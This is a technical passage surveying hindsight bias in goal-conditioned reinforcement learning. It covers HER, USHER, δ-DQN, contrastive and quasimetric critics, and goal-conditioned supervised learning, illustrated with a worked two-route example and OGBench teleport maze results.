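The result does not cover ordinary HER trained on a range of goals, because its Q-function has only one goal input. Hindsight goals from some episodes then lie in the same range as the commanded goals of others, and the input does not indicate whether a goal was commanded or chosen in hindsight.

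### Recordings without commanded goals

The problem is worse for offline learners because their recordings usually contain no commanded goals. If the learner takes every goal from later in the same trajectory, it never labels a failure of the risky action with goal G, so it estimates the action's value as 1.

Goals from the rest of the dataset supply failures, but perhaps too few. Suppose 70% of the goals come from later in the trajectory, 30% come from random states in the dataset, and 1% of those states are G. A success is labeled with G 70.3% of the time and a failure 0.3% of the time, so an action that works half the time has an estimated value of 0.996 instead of 0.5.

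Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting behaviour a path mirage. The agent keeps returning to a route that worked in a few lucky recordings, so it sometimes succeeds but often fails. They illustrate this with the teleport maze from OGBench, in which two entrances each send the agent to one of three exits at random. *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) notes that one of the exits is a dead end, so entering a teleporter is a gamble, much like taking the risky action.

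Some updates also go wrong because they treat every recorded transition as one the agent could repeat at will. In *GTRL* (2026), Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues analyse one such method, which estimates the value of a long route by multiplying the values of two shorter ones, built from single recorded transitions. They prove that, if the data contain every possible transition, the method converges to $\gamma^d$, where d is the number of steps needed when every random event turns out in the agent's favour.

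In one example, a teleporter is equally likely to send the agent to a state one step from the goal or to a ten-step corridor leading to the goal. With γ = 0.99, the method gives the start state a value of 0.980, as if the goal were two steps away. The true value is 0.938, which corresponds to 6.4 steps. More data does not remove this error.

### Multi-step targets cause a different error

To spread successes faster than one-step targets can, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, relabel n consecutive transitions with the same hindsight goal g′ and add up their rewards:

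$$y^{(n)} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r'_{t+i} + \gamma^n Q\bigl(s_{t+n}, \pi(s_{t+n},g'), g'\bigr)$$

They call this multi-step HER, or MHER. Because the agent chose the later actions for the old goal, the target differs from the true value by

$$B = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \gamma^i \left[\, Q\bigl(s_{t+i}, \pi(s_{t+i},g'), g'\bigr) - Q\bigl(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i}, g'\bigr) \right]$$

Each bracket is how much value the agent loses by repeating the recorded action instead of following its policy. The brackets are usually positive, because training pushes the policy towards high-valued actions, so this multi-step error usually makes the targets too low. It disappears when n = 1, but it occurs even in deterministic tasks. Hindsight bias makes values too high and occurs only in tasks with randomness, even when n = 1.

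The safe route shows how the bias arises. Its states are start, A, B and G. If the agent once steps from A back to the start before going on, it takes five steps instead of three. The one-step target for its first move is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is correct, but the five-step target is 0.9⁴ = 0.656. By the formula, the whole difference comes from the step back. At A, going on is worth 0.9 and going back is worth 0.729, so the step back lowers the target by 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.729) = 0.154.

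Yang and colleagues found that MHER got worse as n grew on the simulated arm tasks, and even more so on the simulated hand tasks. The standard remedy, importance sampling, weights each recorded action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. With continuous actions and a deterministic policy, the recorded action almost never exactly matches the current policy's choice, so the weights on the later steps are almost always zero and only the one-step target remains.

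MHER(λ) and model-based MHER are two proposed remedies. MHER(λ) averages the targets for 1 to n steps, with weights proportional to λ, λ² and so on. With the usual settings of λ = 0.7 and n = 3, the one-step target gets 46% of the weight and the three-step target 22%. Model-based MHER trains a network to predict the next state, then simulates the later steps with the current policy. This avoids using the old actions for those steps but adds prediction errors. On eight simulated robot tasks, both methods generally learned faster than HER. MHER(λ) did better on most arm tasks, and the model-based version did better on the hand tasks, where the multi-step error is larger.

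Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, raised n to 7 on robot tasks and 10 in grid worlds. They used deterministic environments to keep hindsight bias out of their results, and divided the multi-step error into shooting bias, which builds up on the way to the goal, and shifting bias, which builds up while the agent stays there.

Shifting bias arises because recorded actions may move the agent off the goal, which adds penalties to the target for a state whose true value is 0. The value of staying at the goal is also used to compute its own target, so errors accumulate. If each update there is too low by 0.1 and γ = 0.98, the value settles at −0.1/(1 − 0.98) = −5, and part of that error spreads to every state on the way to the goal.

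To reduce shifting bias, Wu and Chen stop adding up recorded rewards at the first state that meets the goal and use a one-step target from there. To reduce shooting bias, they weight errors by 0.75 when the target is above the current estimate and by 0.25 when it is below, so the estimate leans towards recordings in which the agent acted well. MHER(λ) with both changes had higher success rates than HER on four of eight tasks and equal rates on the other four. Stopping at the goal helped everywhere, but the uneven weights hurt performance on the sliding task. In the largest grid world, success rates ranged from about 30% to over 95% across runs.

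The uneven weights can inflate value estimates where chance matters, because a high target may reflect luck instead of skill. In the two-route example, the risky action has targets of 1 and 0 equally often. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 raise its estimate from 0.5 to 0.75 without relabeling, and to 0.94 with relabeling at k = 4. Several offline learners use a similar uneven loss, so they can overvalue lucky outcomes even if their choice of goals is sound.

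### Checking a trained agent

The most direct check is to compare the value the agent predicts at the start of an episode with the discounted return it then achieves. Schramm and colleagues report the average return minus the predicted value, so an overestimate gives a negative number. In the two-route example with k = 4, the agent predicts 0.833 and achieves 0.5 on average. A hundred test episodes give a standard error of 0.05, which is small enough to detect this gap.

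The test must use new episodes with commanded goals, including episodes that fail. Wu and Chen measure their two biases only on successful episodes. This makes sense in deterministic tasks, but it would hide hindsight bias. In the two-route example, every successful episode on the risky route returns 1, so a prediction of 0.833 would look too low.

Cutting episodes short can also distort the comparison between predicted values and measured returns. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.98, an agent that never succeeds has a true value of −50, but the discounted rewards from a 50-step episode add up to only −31.8. A correct prediction would appear 18 points too low. If the agent would have gone on failing, the tester should add the missing 0.98⁵⁰ × (−50) = −18.2 to the measured return.

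A gap at the start state does not identify its cause, so the next step is to vary the amount of chance. Schramm and colleagues did this with a simulated car whose steering and other actions were subject to random noise. HER performed well when the noise was low and tended to overestimate more as it rose. The two-route example with k = 4 shows why the gap need not grow steadily:

| p | True value of the risky action | Estimate | Route taken | Gap at the start |
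|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Risky (correct) | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.98 | Risky (correct) | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.92 | Risky (wrong) | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 | Risky (wrong) | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.68 | Safe (correct) | 0 |

The estimate for the risky action has its largest error in the last row, but the check misses it because the agent takes the safe route. The same happens at p = 0.5 with k = 3, where the estimate of 0.8 is just below 0.81. In that case, a small change in the task could make the agent choose the risky action. To find such errors, a tester can force the suspect action at the start, let the policy continue from there, and compare the return with that action's Q-value.

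If a gap remains when the noise is zero, hindsight bias is not the cause. Retraining with one-step targets shows whether multi-step error is. A gap that grows with the noise is good evidence of hindsight bias but not proof, since taking the maximum over uncertain Q-values also inflates them. Retraining with different values of k helps separate these two causes, because hindsight bias should shrink as k falls and vanish at k = 0, provided the agent can still learn the task without relabeling.

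A tester can't remove randomness from a physical robot, but can repeat one action many times from the same starting position and count how often it succeeds. If it works 10 times out of 20 and the learned values imply that it nearly always works, training has probably treated lucky outcomes as ones the action reliably produces.

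## Correcting the bias where outcomes depend on chance

In the two-route example, relabeling adds successes but no failures for the goal G, so the learner values the risky action at 0.833 instead of 0.5. The most direct remedy is to give the failures in the buffer more weight.

### Reweighting the records

USHER, the method of Schramm and colleagues, does this by importance weighting. Their formula from the previous section shows how choosing the goal after the outcome distorts the chance of each next state. USHER undoes the distortion by multiplying each record's squared error by the inverse of that ratio. In its simplest form the weight is

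$$W = \frac{\Pr(g_r \mid s,a)}{\Pr(g_r \mid s')}$$

If an outcome s′ made it very likely that the learner would pick the goal $g_r$, the record counts for less.

Computing the weight W requires the separate goal inputs from the previous section, the policy goal $g_\pi$ and the reward goal $g_r$. Where the agent goes after s′ depends on $g_\pi$, the goal it is trying to reach, so the chance that the episode later supplies $g_r$ also depends on $g_\pi$. If $g_\pi$ is fixed, the probabilities in W refer to one policy, and a network can learn from recorded episodes how likely each future goal is.

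Weighting alone would not fix the two-route example. If the learner used only hindsight goals, every record for G would be a success, because a success always supplies G as a goal and a fall into the trap never does. Each success would get a weight of 0.5/1 = 0.5. A failure would get 0.5/0, but there are no failures to weight. The best fit to the records would therefore still be 1, even with the lower weight on each success.

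USHER therefore mixes in reward goals drawn without regard to the outcome. G is the only commanded goal in the example, so an independent draw always gives G. If one goal in five comes from such a draw, the records for G look like this:

| Outcome | Chance that the record's goal is G | Share of records for G | Weight | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches G | 1 | 0.833 | 0.6/1 = 0.6 | 0.5 |
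| Agent falls into the trap | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.6/0.2 = 3 | 0.5 |

The weighted average is 0.5, the true value, and the agent takes the safe route.

When few goals are independent, the estimate is still right on average, but it depends on very few records. If one goal in a hundred is independent, failures make up 1% of the records for G and each has a weight of 50.5. By the usual measure of effective sample size, 100 records for G are then equivalent to about 4 equally weighted ones, compared with about 56 when one goal in five is independent.

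The learned goal distribution also has to be accurate, but only errors in the bottom of the fraction affect the estimate, because the top is the same for both outcomes of an action. If the network wrongly gives an agent in the trap a 10% chance of going on to reach G, failures get too little weight and the estimate rises to 0.58. Schramm and colleagues call the algorithm "asymptotically unbiased", which doesn't rule out bias in a half-trained network.

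If each action has only one possible next state, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so every weight is 1 and USHER counts all records equally, as HER does. Someone unsure whether a task is noisy enough to need the correction therefore risks little by using it, provided the goal distribution is accurate. The correction does take more computing time, since the learner also has to train and evaluate the network that estimates this distribution.

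### Two earlier corrections

Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, also set out to remove hindsight bias, but they address a different error. When the learner swaps the goal, it keeps the recorded action, though the policy would probably have chosen another action for the new goal. They argue that the replay therefore overstates how likely the recorded action was. To correct this, they make hindsight rewards higher than real ones. For instance, if the reward is −1 for missing the commanded goal and 0 for meeting it, the reward for missing a hindsight goal might be −0.5.

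The diagnosis does not fit DDPG, the learner they used, because DDPG computes a one-step target for whatever action the record contains, whether or not the policy would have chosen it. The remedy also does not deal with chance. In the two-route example with rewards of 0 and 1 and k = 4, doubling the hindsight rewards raises the risky action's estimate from 0.833 to 1.5 and the safe route's from 0.81 to 1.458. Both grow by a factor of 1.8, so the agent still chooses the risky action.

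With rewards of −1 and 0, the agent's choice depends on the specific numbers. Halving the hindsight penalties makes long routes look better, because many of their steps carry the reduced penalty. At p = 0.5, this happens to make the agent choose the safe route. At p = 0.7, the agent values the risky action at −0.79 and the safe route at −1.31, so it chooses the risky action, although the true values are −3 and −1.9.

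ARCHER sped up learning in Lanka and Wu's tests on two simulated tasks. In one, an arm with two joints has to put its tip on a target, and in the other, a similar arm has to flick a spinner to a given angle. Over five random seeds, raising hindsight rewards helped on both tasks and lowering them hurt. The pattern held when Lanka and Wu changed the sign of the reward, made the targets larger, or switched from the final rule to the future rule. But these simulators are essentially deterministic, and HER's learning targets are already correct in deterministic environments, so the gain must come from something other than removing bias. Plain HER also caught up in some experiments, which suggests that the higher rewards mainly strengthen the early learning signal.

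The other correction is bias-corrected HER (BHER). In *Addressing Hindsight Bias in Multigoal Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2023) start from the observation that hindsight goals change how likely the sampled transitions and trajectories are. They report that BHER beat several leading methods on robotics tasks. Schramm and colleagues reject the derivation, saying it treats the next state as independent of the goal.

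The two positions may be compatible, even though BHER's premise is that hindsight goals do alter likelihoods, because they may concern different factors in a trajectory's probability. That probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities, π(a | s, g), and the environment's transition probabilities, $p(s' \mid s,a)$. Swapping the goal changes the action probabilities. If a derivation assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same, they cancel, and the correction adjusts only for how likely the agent was to choose each action. In the two-route example, every attempt had G as its commanded goal, so such a correction would give every record the same weight and leave the estimate at 0.833.

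If that is how BHER works, Schramm and colleagues are right that it does not handle chance. Bai and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Good results on robotics tasks would not show that BHER handles chance, because most simulated robots behave almost deterministically.

### Adding the reward without waiting for it

A learner could avoid this bias by drawing the goal g independently of the outcome, as ordinary goal-conditioned Q-learning does. But it would then rarely receive a reward. In a space one unit wide in each direction, a random position lies within 0.1 of a given goal about once in 2,000 tries in four dimensions, and about once in 194,000 in six.

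Blier and Ollivier found that the learner does not have to wait for these rare events, because it can calculate their average effect. Suppose there are n goals, all equally likely, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever its current state s satisfies the goal. For simplicity, let each state satisfy exactly one goal, m(s). A random draw picks that goal one time in n. With a learning rate η, the reward therefore raises the entry Q(s, a, m(s)) by η/n per transition on average, and affects no other entry. The learner can make that change every time. If it stores q = nQ, to get rid of the small factor, the update has two parts:

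$$q(s,a,m(s)) \leftarrow q(s,a,m(s)) + \eta$$

$$q(s,a,g) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,q(s,a,g) + \eta\gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a',g)$$

The first line credits the goal the agent is at now. The second line has no reward term; it uses an independently drawn g and propagates values back from the next state.

In a continuous space, Blier and Ollivier divide the reward by the volume of the region that counts as reaching the goal, then shrink that region to a point. The reward becomes a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike with a total weight of 1, so they call the method δ-DQN. Because the chance of hitting an exact point is zero in a noisy world, q becomes a probability density. For a fixed goal, this density still ranks actions correctly.

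The two-route example has five states (the start, A, B, G and the trap), and each is drawn as the goal equally often. In state G, every visit adds η to the entry for goal G, and one visit in five subtracts ηq, so the entry settles at 5. The risky action leads to G half the time and to the trap, worth 0, the other half, so its entry settles at 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25. The entry for the safe route settles at 0.9³ × 5 = 3.645. Dividing by 5 gives 0.45 and 0.729, which are the true values of 0.5 and 0.81 multiplied by 0.9, because the reward arrives one step later here. The safe route has the higher value, so the agent takes it.

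HER's update looks similar to δ-DQN's when the hindsight goal is the one the agent has just achieved. But HER uses that goal for the whole update, including the part that depends on the next state, whereas δ-DQN draws a new goal for that part.

### Where δ-DQN works and where it fails

Blier and Ollivier's main test was the torus, the noisy wrap-around space from the previous section, where HER fails with the freeze action and Q-learning with independent goals fails in six dimensions. δ-DQN learned despite the freeze action and did better than Q-learning with independent goals in every version of the test. HER was still the fastest method wherever it could learn.

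That advantage did not carry over to harder tasks. In tori with still more dimensions, δ-DQN failed to learn, while HER still could. On the Fetch robot, all the methods learned the easy reaching task, but δ-DQN failed on pushing, which HER can learn. A pushing goal has only three coordinates, so the number of goal dimensions can't fully explain δ-DQN's failures.

Blier and Ollivier suggest two reasons. First, a network has to represent q accurately both next to the goal, where it is very large, and everywhere else, where it is close to zero. Second, the updates have high variance. The direct credit reaches only the state where the agent is already at the goal. That value moves back one step only when the second line of the update samples the right goal, which happens about once in 10,000 visits for a table learner with 10,000 goals. HER's future rule picks goals that lie ahead on the same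 trajectory, so it moves the value back much sooner.

Choosing goals more closely related to the current state would help, but Blier and Ollivier saw no obvious way to do so without reintroducing the bias. One attempt, USHER, came a year later. It keeps the hindsight goals and uses weights to correct the bias.

### Critics that estimate where an action leads

Contrastive learning predicts the goal instead of conditioning on it. HER estimates how well an action turned out among records that already have the goal g. A contrastive critic estimates how likely g is to follow the action, which is close to the term Pr(g | s, a) in the weight W.

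Training needs no rewards. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, describe a common version. The learner takes a state and action from a recording, together with a state from later in the same recording. The number of steps between them is random, with longer gaps less likely. For each such later state, the critic has to pick out the state-action pair that really preceded it from a batch of others. The critic that does this best gives the score

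$$f(s,a,g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)\,C(g)}$$

where p(g | s, a) is the chance that a randomly chosen later state is g, and p(g) is the same chance averaged over all the data. The factor C(g) depends only on the goal. It therefore has no effect on which action scores best for a given goal.

In the two-route example, suppose the agent stays wherever it ends up and the gap is k steps with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}$. After the risky action, a later state is G half the time. On the safe route, a later state is G only if the gap is at least three steps, which has probability 0.9² = 0.81. So the critic ranks the routes by 0.5 and 0.81, their true values. All its positive examples come from hindsight, as HER's do, but failures still count because each fall into the trap adds later states that are the trap, which lowers the share that are G.

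The recordings have to include the failures. If they contained only successful demonstrations, every later state after the risky action would be G, and the estimate would go back to 1.

Another limitation is that the critic measures what happened after an action when the recorded agent carried on in its own way. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point about distances, noting that contrastive learning recovers the distance for the behaviour in the data, not the shortest achievable one. Suppose the recorded agent set off on the safe route but stopped at A half the time. The safe route then scores 0.405, below the risky action's 0.5, because its score includes failures caused by the agent's stopping rather than by the route. This error lowers the scores of actions that need good decisions afterwards, so it can push an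 agent towards a gamble even though the critic has scored the gamble correctly.

An agent that is still collecting data can reduce the problem by choosing the actions its critic prefers, so that its next recordings come from improved behaviour. An offline learner can make only one such improvement. Even so, Myers and colleagues note that methods of this kind often outperform Q-learning, whose estimates build on each other and accumulate errors. They consider it unclear which error is larger.

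### Results in the teleport mazes

OGBench offers a public test of all this. Its teleport maze is the same size as its large maze but contains the random teleporters described earlier. Park and colleagues intended it to catch learners that are misled by lucky outcomes. These are success rates in percent, from recordings of a noisy expert walking between random goals:

| Learner | PointMaze: large | PointMaze: teleport | AntMaze: large | AntMaze: teleport |
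|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 29 | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| GCIVL | 45 | 45 | 16 | 39 |
| GCIQL | 34 | 24 | 34 | 35 |
| QRL | 86 | 4 | 75 | 35 |
| CRL | 39 | 24 | 83 | 53 |
| HIQL | 58 | 18 | 91 | 42 |

Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL) falls from 86% to 4% in PointMaze. A quasimetric is a distance that can differ by direction but obeys the triangle inequality, so going from s to g through any third state w is never shorter than the distance from s to g. In effect, QRL finds shortest paths through a map of recorded transitions. On that map, a teleporter has a one-step link to each of its three exits, so QRL computes the shortest path as if the agent could choose the best exit.

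HIQL, a hierarchical learner that picks subgoals, also succeeded much less often. Park and colleagues point out that both methods learn only the values of states, with no separate Q-function. This matters in the two-route example, where the recordings lead from the start state to outcomes worth 1, 0 and 0.81. If a learner favours high outcomes without tracking actions, its estimate of the start state's value drifts towards 1. With Q-values, it can first average the 1 and the 0 for the risky action to get 0.5, then compare that with 0.81.

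They describe CRL, the contrastive learner, as generally robust to chance, and its 53% is the highest score in any of the teleport mazes, but the overall evidence is more mixed. GCIVL also learns only state values, yet its score did not fall in PointMaze when teleporters were added, and it was the best method there. In AntMaze, its score more than doubled. On recordings of random exploration, HIQL rose from 4% to 34% and CRL from 0% to 20%.

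Teleporters probably help an agent that is bad at walking long distances, because two exits in three lead somewhere it can continue from. An agent can therefore score high in a teleport maze by gambling on teleporters, and the comparison with the large maze reflects both the harm of misjudging chance and the benefit of a shortcut. QRL's collapse in PointMaze is hard to explain except by misjudged chance, but smaller differences in the table are weak evidence of it. A fairer check would count how often each agent enters a teleporter when a safe route exists.

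### Distances that average over chance

The triangle inequality is not what misled QRL. Myers and colleagues point out that suitably defined distances obey it even in random environments. The trouble comes from counting every recorded transition as a step the agent can repeat at will. Their method, temporal metric distillation (TMD), keeps the quasimetric network and changes how distances pass through an action:

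$$d((s,a),g) = -\log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[e^{-d(s',g)}\right] - \log \gamma$$

The term $e^{-d}$ behaves like a discounted chance of arriving. TMD averages these chances over the possible next states, then converts the average back into a distance. In the two-route example, G is at distance 0 from itself and the trap is infinitely far from G, so the chances are 1 and 0. The risky action gets a distance of −log 0.5 − log 0.9 = 0.80. Each certain step adds −log 0.9 = 0.105, so the safe route is shorter, at 0.32. A shortest-path method would give the risky action 0.105 and so prefer it. Averaging the distances themselves would also fail, because any action that might lead to the trap would get an infinite distance.

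TMD starts from a contrastive critic, so it also has to get from the recorded behaviour to the best behaviour. It does this by requiring the distance from a state s to the pair (s, a) to be zero for every action a, on the grounds that choosing an action takes no time. By the triangle inequality, s is then no further from the goal than the pair (s, a) with the best action. In the case where the recorded agent stopped at A half the time, the distance from A now depends on the option of walking on, so the recorded stops no longer increase it.

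Myers and colleagues prove that applying these rules repeatedly converges to the optimal distances, whatever policy collected the data, as long as the data covers all states and actions. In practice, the network's design guarantees the triangle inequality, while penalties in the loss enforce the other two rules only approximately. They report gains on tasks that require combining pieces of several recordings, where contrastive methods are weak, and on noisy, high-dimensional tasks, where quasimetric methods are weak.

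Much of the newest work on distant goals still does not account for chance. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, study only deterministic environments. Their method, DCRL, repeatedly splits a recorded route at its midpoint, learns the short pieces first, and multiplies their values to value the whole route. This raised the best average score on five of OGBench's hardest long tasks from 55 to 64. The multiplication assumes that each recorded step would have the same result if repeated. Under this rule, a single recorded jump from the start to G would have a target of 0.9, however often the same jump failed, while the safe route would have 0.729. Jeon and Lee also train another objective on goals from the whole dataset, which includes failures, but this objective gives extra weight to high targets.

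Changing what counts as a goal does not correct this bias either. GS-HER, Vélez García and colleagues' method for relabeling with sets of goals, leaves the learner's objective unchanged, so a learner that overvalues lucky outcomes will continue to do so. Its test tasks do not include a teleport maze.

### Which correction to use

Whether to correct the bias depends more on the kind of noise than on the amount. If the agent can make up for a bad outcome on the next step, as with a slightly unsteady robot arm, plain HER is usually the best choice and a correction mostly adds work. A correction is worthwhile when one action can ruin an attempt for good, or when forcing the agent to take a suspect action shows that the action succeeds much less often than its Q-value implies.

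Lowering k takes no extra work and is worth trying before anything more elaborate. But it reduces the bias without eliminating it, and learning slows down if successes become too rare.

If there are few goals, or random behaviour reaches them fairly often, the learner can train on independently drawn goals instead of hindsight goals. δ-DQN extends this approach to goals that the agent rarely reaches, but the evidence for it comes only from small artificial problems. It failed on FetchPush, which is a reason not to start with it on a robot.

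USHER is the natural choice when a robot or simulator is still collecting data, some risky actions can't be undone, and the agent needs hindsight goals to learn anything, because it corrects the bias from chance while keeping those goals. Its extra network evaluations matter little when each attempt on the real machine is slow, but they matter more in a fast simulator, where it makes sense to compare USHER with plain HER given the same computing time.

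With fixed recordings, a contrastive critic is a sensible default if the recorded agent was reasonably competent and its failures are still in the data. TMD is the better candidate when the learner has to combine parts of poor recordings into good routes, and those recordings cover most states and actions. Methods that treat every recorded transition as repeatable, such as QRL, should be used only for tasks where transitions are repeatable.

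## Imitating relabeled attempts instead of estimating values

The corrections in the previous section all repair an estimated value. Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) does without values. It treats whatever an attempt reached as the goal and trains the policy to repeat the attempt's actions for that goal. Each round has three steps:

1. Command a variety of goals and record the current policy's attempts.
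2. Label each recorded state and action with a goal g′ that the same attempt reached later.
3. Train the policy to predict the recorded action from the state and the label, by maximizing the average of $\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g')$.

The new policy then makes the attempts for the next round. The learner needs no reward function, and step 3 is ordinary supervised learning, like training a classifier.

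Upside-down reinforcement learning (UDRL) also labels each action with the number of steps from that action to the goal, so a command has the form "reach g in h steps". *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) treats GCSL as the special case of UDRL in which h is fixed.

### What the lower bound guarantees

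Ghosh and colleagues introduced GCSL and, according to Štrupl and colleagues, proved that it optimizes a lower bound on goal-reaching performance. In a task with a single action per attempt, a bound of this kind takes a few lines to derive, and the derivation shows how much the bound guarantees.

Let b(a) be the share of all recorded attempts that took action a, whatever their commanded goal. Let p(g | a) be the chance that a leads to g, and let P(g) be the share of all attempts that reached g. Among those, the share that took a is $b(a \mid g) = b(a)\,p(g \mid a)/P(g)$. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, the new policy's success rate J(g) satisfies

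$$\log J(g) \ \ge\ \log P(g) + \sum_a b(a \mid g)\left[\log \pi(a \mid g) - \log b(a)\right]$$

The only part that depends on the new policy is the average of log π(a | g) over the relabeled records, which GCSL maximizes. Copying the recorded proportions, π(a | g) = b(a | g), maximizes this average. The right-hand side is then at least log P(g), so the new policy reaches g at least as often as the recorded attempts did.

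But those attempts include ones aimed at other goals, so the bound allows the new policy to do worse at g than the old policy did when commanded to reach g.

### The two-route example, round by round

This happens in the two-route example. If we ignore travel time, the risky action is worth 0.5 and the safe route is worth 1. We assume that the trap is also a goal and that the agent receives the two commands equally often.

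Only the risky action leads to the trap, so after one round the policy always takes that action when the trap is the goal. Half of those attempts miss the trap and land on G, and GCSL relabels them as demonstrations of how to reach G.

Let x be the chance that the policy takes the risky action when commanded to reach G. In 100 attempts at each goal, the records that reach G contain 50x + 50 risky actions and 100(1 − x) safe ones. The new policy copies these proportions:

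$$x' = \frac{50x + 50}{50x + 50 + 100(1-x)} = \frac{1+x}{3-x}$$

If the learner imitates only the episodes that commanded G, the extra 50 risky actions disappear and the update becomes

$$x' = \frac{x}{2-x}$$

Starting from an agent that chooses at random, the two versions develop as follows:

| Round | GCSL: chance of the risky action for G | GCSL: success at G | Only episodes that commanded G: chance of the risky action | Success at G |
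|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 75% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.333 | 83% | 0.333 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.2 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70% | 0.111 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.667 | 67% | 0.059 | 97% |
| Limit | 1 | 50% | 0 | 100% |

The first round of GCSL improves the policy, but every later round makes it worse. In round 2, the recorded attempts reach G two-thirds of the time across both commands. The new policy reaches it 75% of the time, which satisfies the bound but is below the old policy's 83%. A larger network or more data would not change this, since the calculation already assumes a perfect fit to unlimited data.

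HER errs on this task by overestimating the value of the risky action. GCSL errs because it counts how often each action appears among the successes instead of comparing success rates, and an action can appear there often just because the agent takes it often for other reasons.

The outcome depends on the share c of episodes with G as the command. If c is above one half, x settles at (1 − c)/c, and the agent succeeds 83% of the time for c = 0.75 and 94% for c = 0.9. If c is one half or less, x tends to 1.

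However, imitating only the episodes in which the agent was commanded to reach G loses most of the benefit of relabeling, because an agent that has never reached G on command would have nothing to imitate.

### Undoing the average

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explain the failure by splitting each round into two steps. The first averages the policies for all commands into one, β(a | s), weighting each command by how often the agent has it when it is in state s. The second multiplies each action's probability by its Q-value for the goal:

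$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s,g) \propto Q(s,a,g)\,\beta(a \mid s)$$

The second step always improves on the average policy, but the averaging can lose more than the second step regains. Counterexamples prove that GCSL can miss the best policy, that a single round can make the policy worse, and that repeated rounds can make it steadily worse.

Averaging does no harm if attempts at different goals pass through different states, and it can reduce noise if the goals need similar actions. It hurts when the goals share states but need different actions, as G and the trap do. A user who cares about only one goal can avoid averaging by commanding that goal in every episode.

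For several goals, the proposed fix is to train a second policy, $\pi_N(a \mid s)$, which imitates all recorded actions without seeing a goal. The learner then updates the old goal-conditioned policy by the ratio of the two:

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s,g) \propto \frac{\pi(a \mid s,g)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s,g)$$

In round 2 of the example, GCSL gives the risky action and the safe route a probability of 0.5 each for G. Over all attempts, the agent took the risky action two-thirds of the time and the safe route one-third. Dividing GCSL's probabilities by these frequencies gives 0.75 for the risky action and 1.5 for the safe route, which are in the same proportion as the true success rates of 0.5 and 1. Multiplying these ratios by the old probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, then normalizing, gives the risky action a new probability of 0.2. This matches the table's fourth column, but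 here the learner used every attempt.

In longer tasks, the ratio reflects how well an action works if the agent then follows the average policy rather than the policy for g. To prove convergence, Eysenbach and colleagues therefore discard any attempt whose probability under the two goals' policies differs by more than a fraction ε. The remaining error is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. This is 4,900ε when γ = 0.98, so the guarantee requires a very strict filter. They left the filter out of their main experiments and found it unnecessary.

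On the benchmark tasks from the GCSL paper, the fix produced a median gain of only 3%. Skewing the distribution of actions raised the median gain to 149%, and skewing the goals raised it to 62%. In a small navigation task with one goal commanded nine times as often as the other, plain GCSL learned a near-optimal policy only for the common goal. The problem can therefore go unnoticed on evenly balanced benchmarks.

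### When the recordings contain luck

Chance can mislead imitation even in a single round with one fixed set of recordings. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) study policies commanded with a desired total reward, such as the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learns to predict actions from states and returns. In their gambling example, the recorded agent picks three actions equally often. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses enough the other half to average −2.5. The third never pays exactly 1.

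Among the recordings that earned 1, two-thirds took the sure action and one-third took the gamble. A policy that imitates them earns

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) = -0.17$$

although the command was to earn 1, because selecting recordings by their outcome removed the losing gambles.

Štrupl and colleagues show that repeating the process may not help. They prove that the policies cannot converge to the best ones if, in some state with one step left, two goals need different actions but every action has some chance of reaching either goal. GCSL starts from one average policy for both goals and multiplies each action's probability by its chance of reaching the goal, so it can remove a wrong action entirely only if that chance is zero.

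The demonstration has two states, each the goal equally often, and two actions. Each action leads to its own state with probability α and to the other state otherwise. By symmetry, the average policy takes each action half the time, so after one round the agent picks the right action with probability α, and this probability stays the same in later rounds. With α = 0.6, its success rate is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, compared with 0.6 for always picking the right action and 0.5 for guessing. Even an agent that starts with the best policy falls to 0.52 in one round. "Diverge" in the paper's title refers to this settling away from the optimum.

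The loss in this example is (1 − α)(2α − 1), which is about 0.08 for α = 0.6 and about 0.01 for α = 0.99. The loss here is therefore small when transitions are nearly deterministic, and in a fully deterministic environment UDRL converges to the best policy.

### Conditioning only on what the agent controls

Paster and colleagues prove that an imitating policy, given unlimited data, reliably fulfils a command if and only if the command doesn't help predict the next state once the history and actions are known. The command "took the safe route" meets this condition, but "reached G" fails it because it implies that the risky action, if taken, turned out well.

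Their method, ESPER, builds suitable commands in three stages:

1. One network sorts the recorded trajectories into clusters. It learns to make the cluster label useful for predicting the agent's actions and useless for predicting the environment's next state. A second network trains against it by trying to predict the next state from the label.
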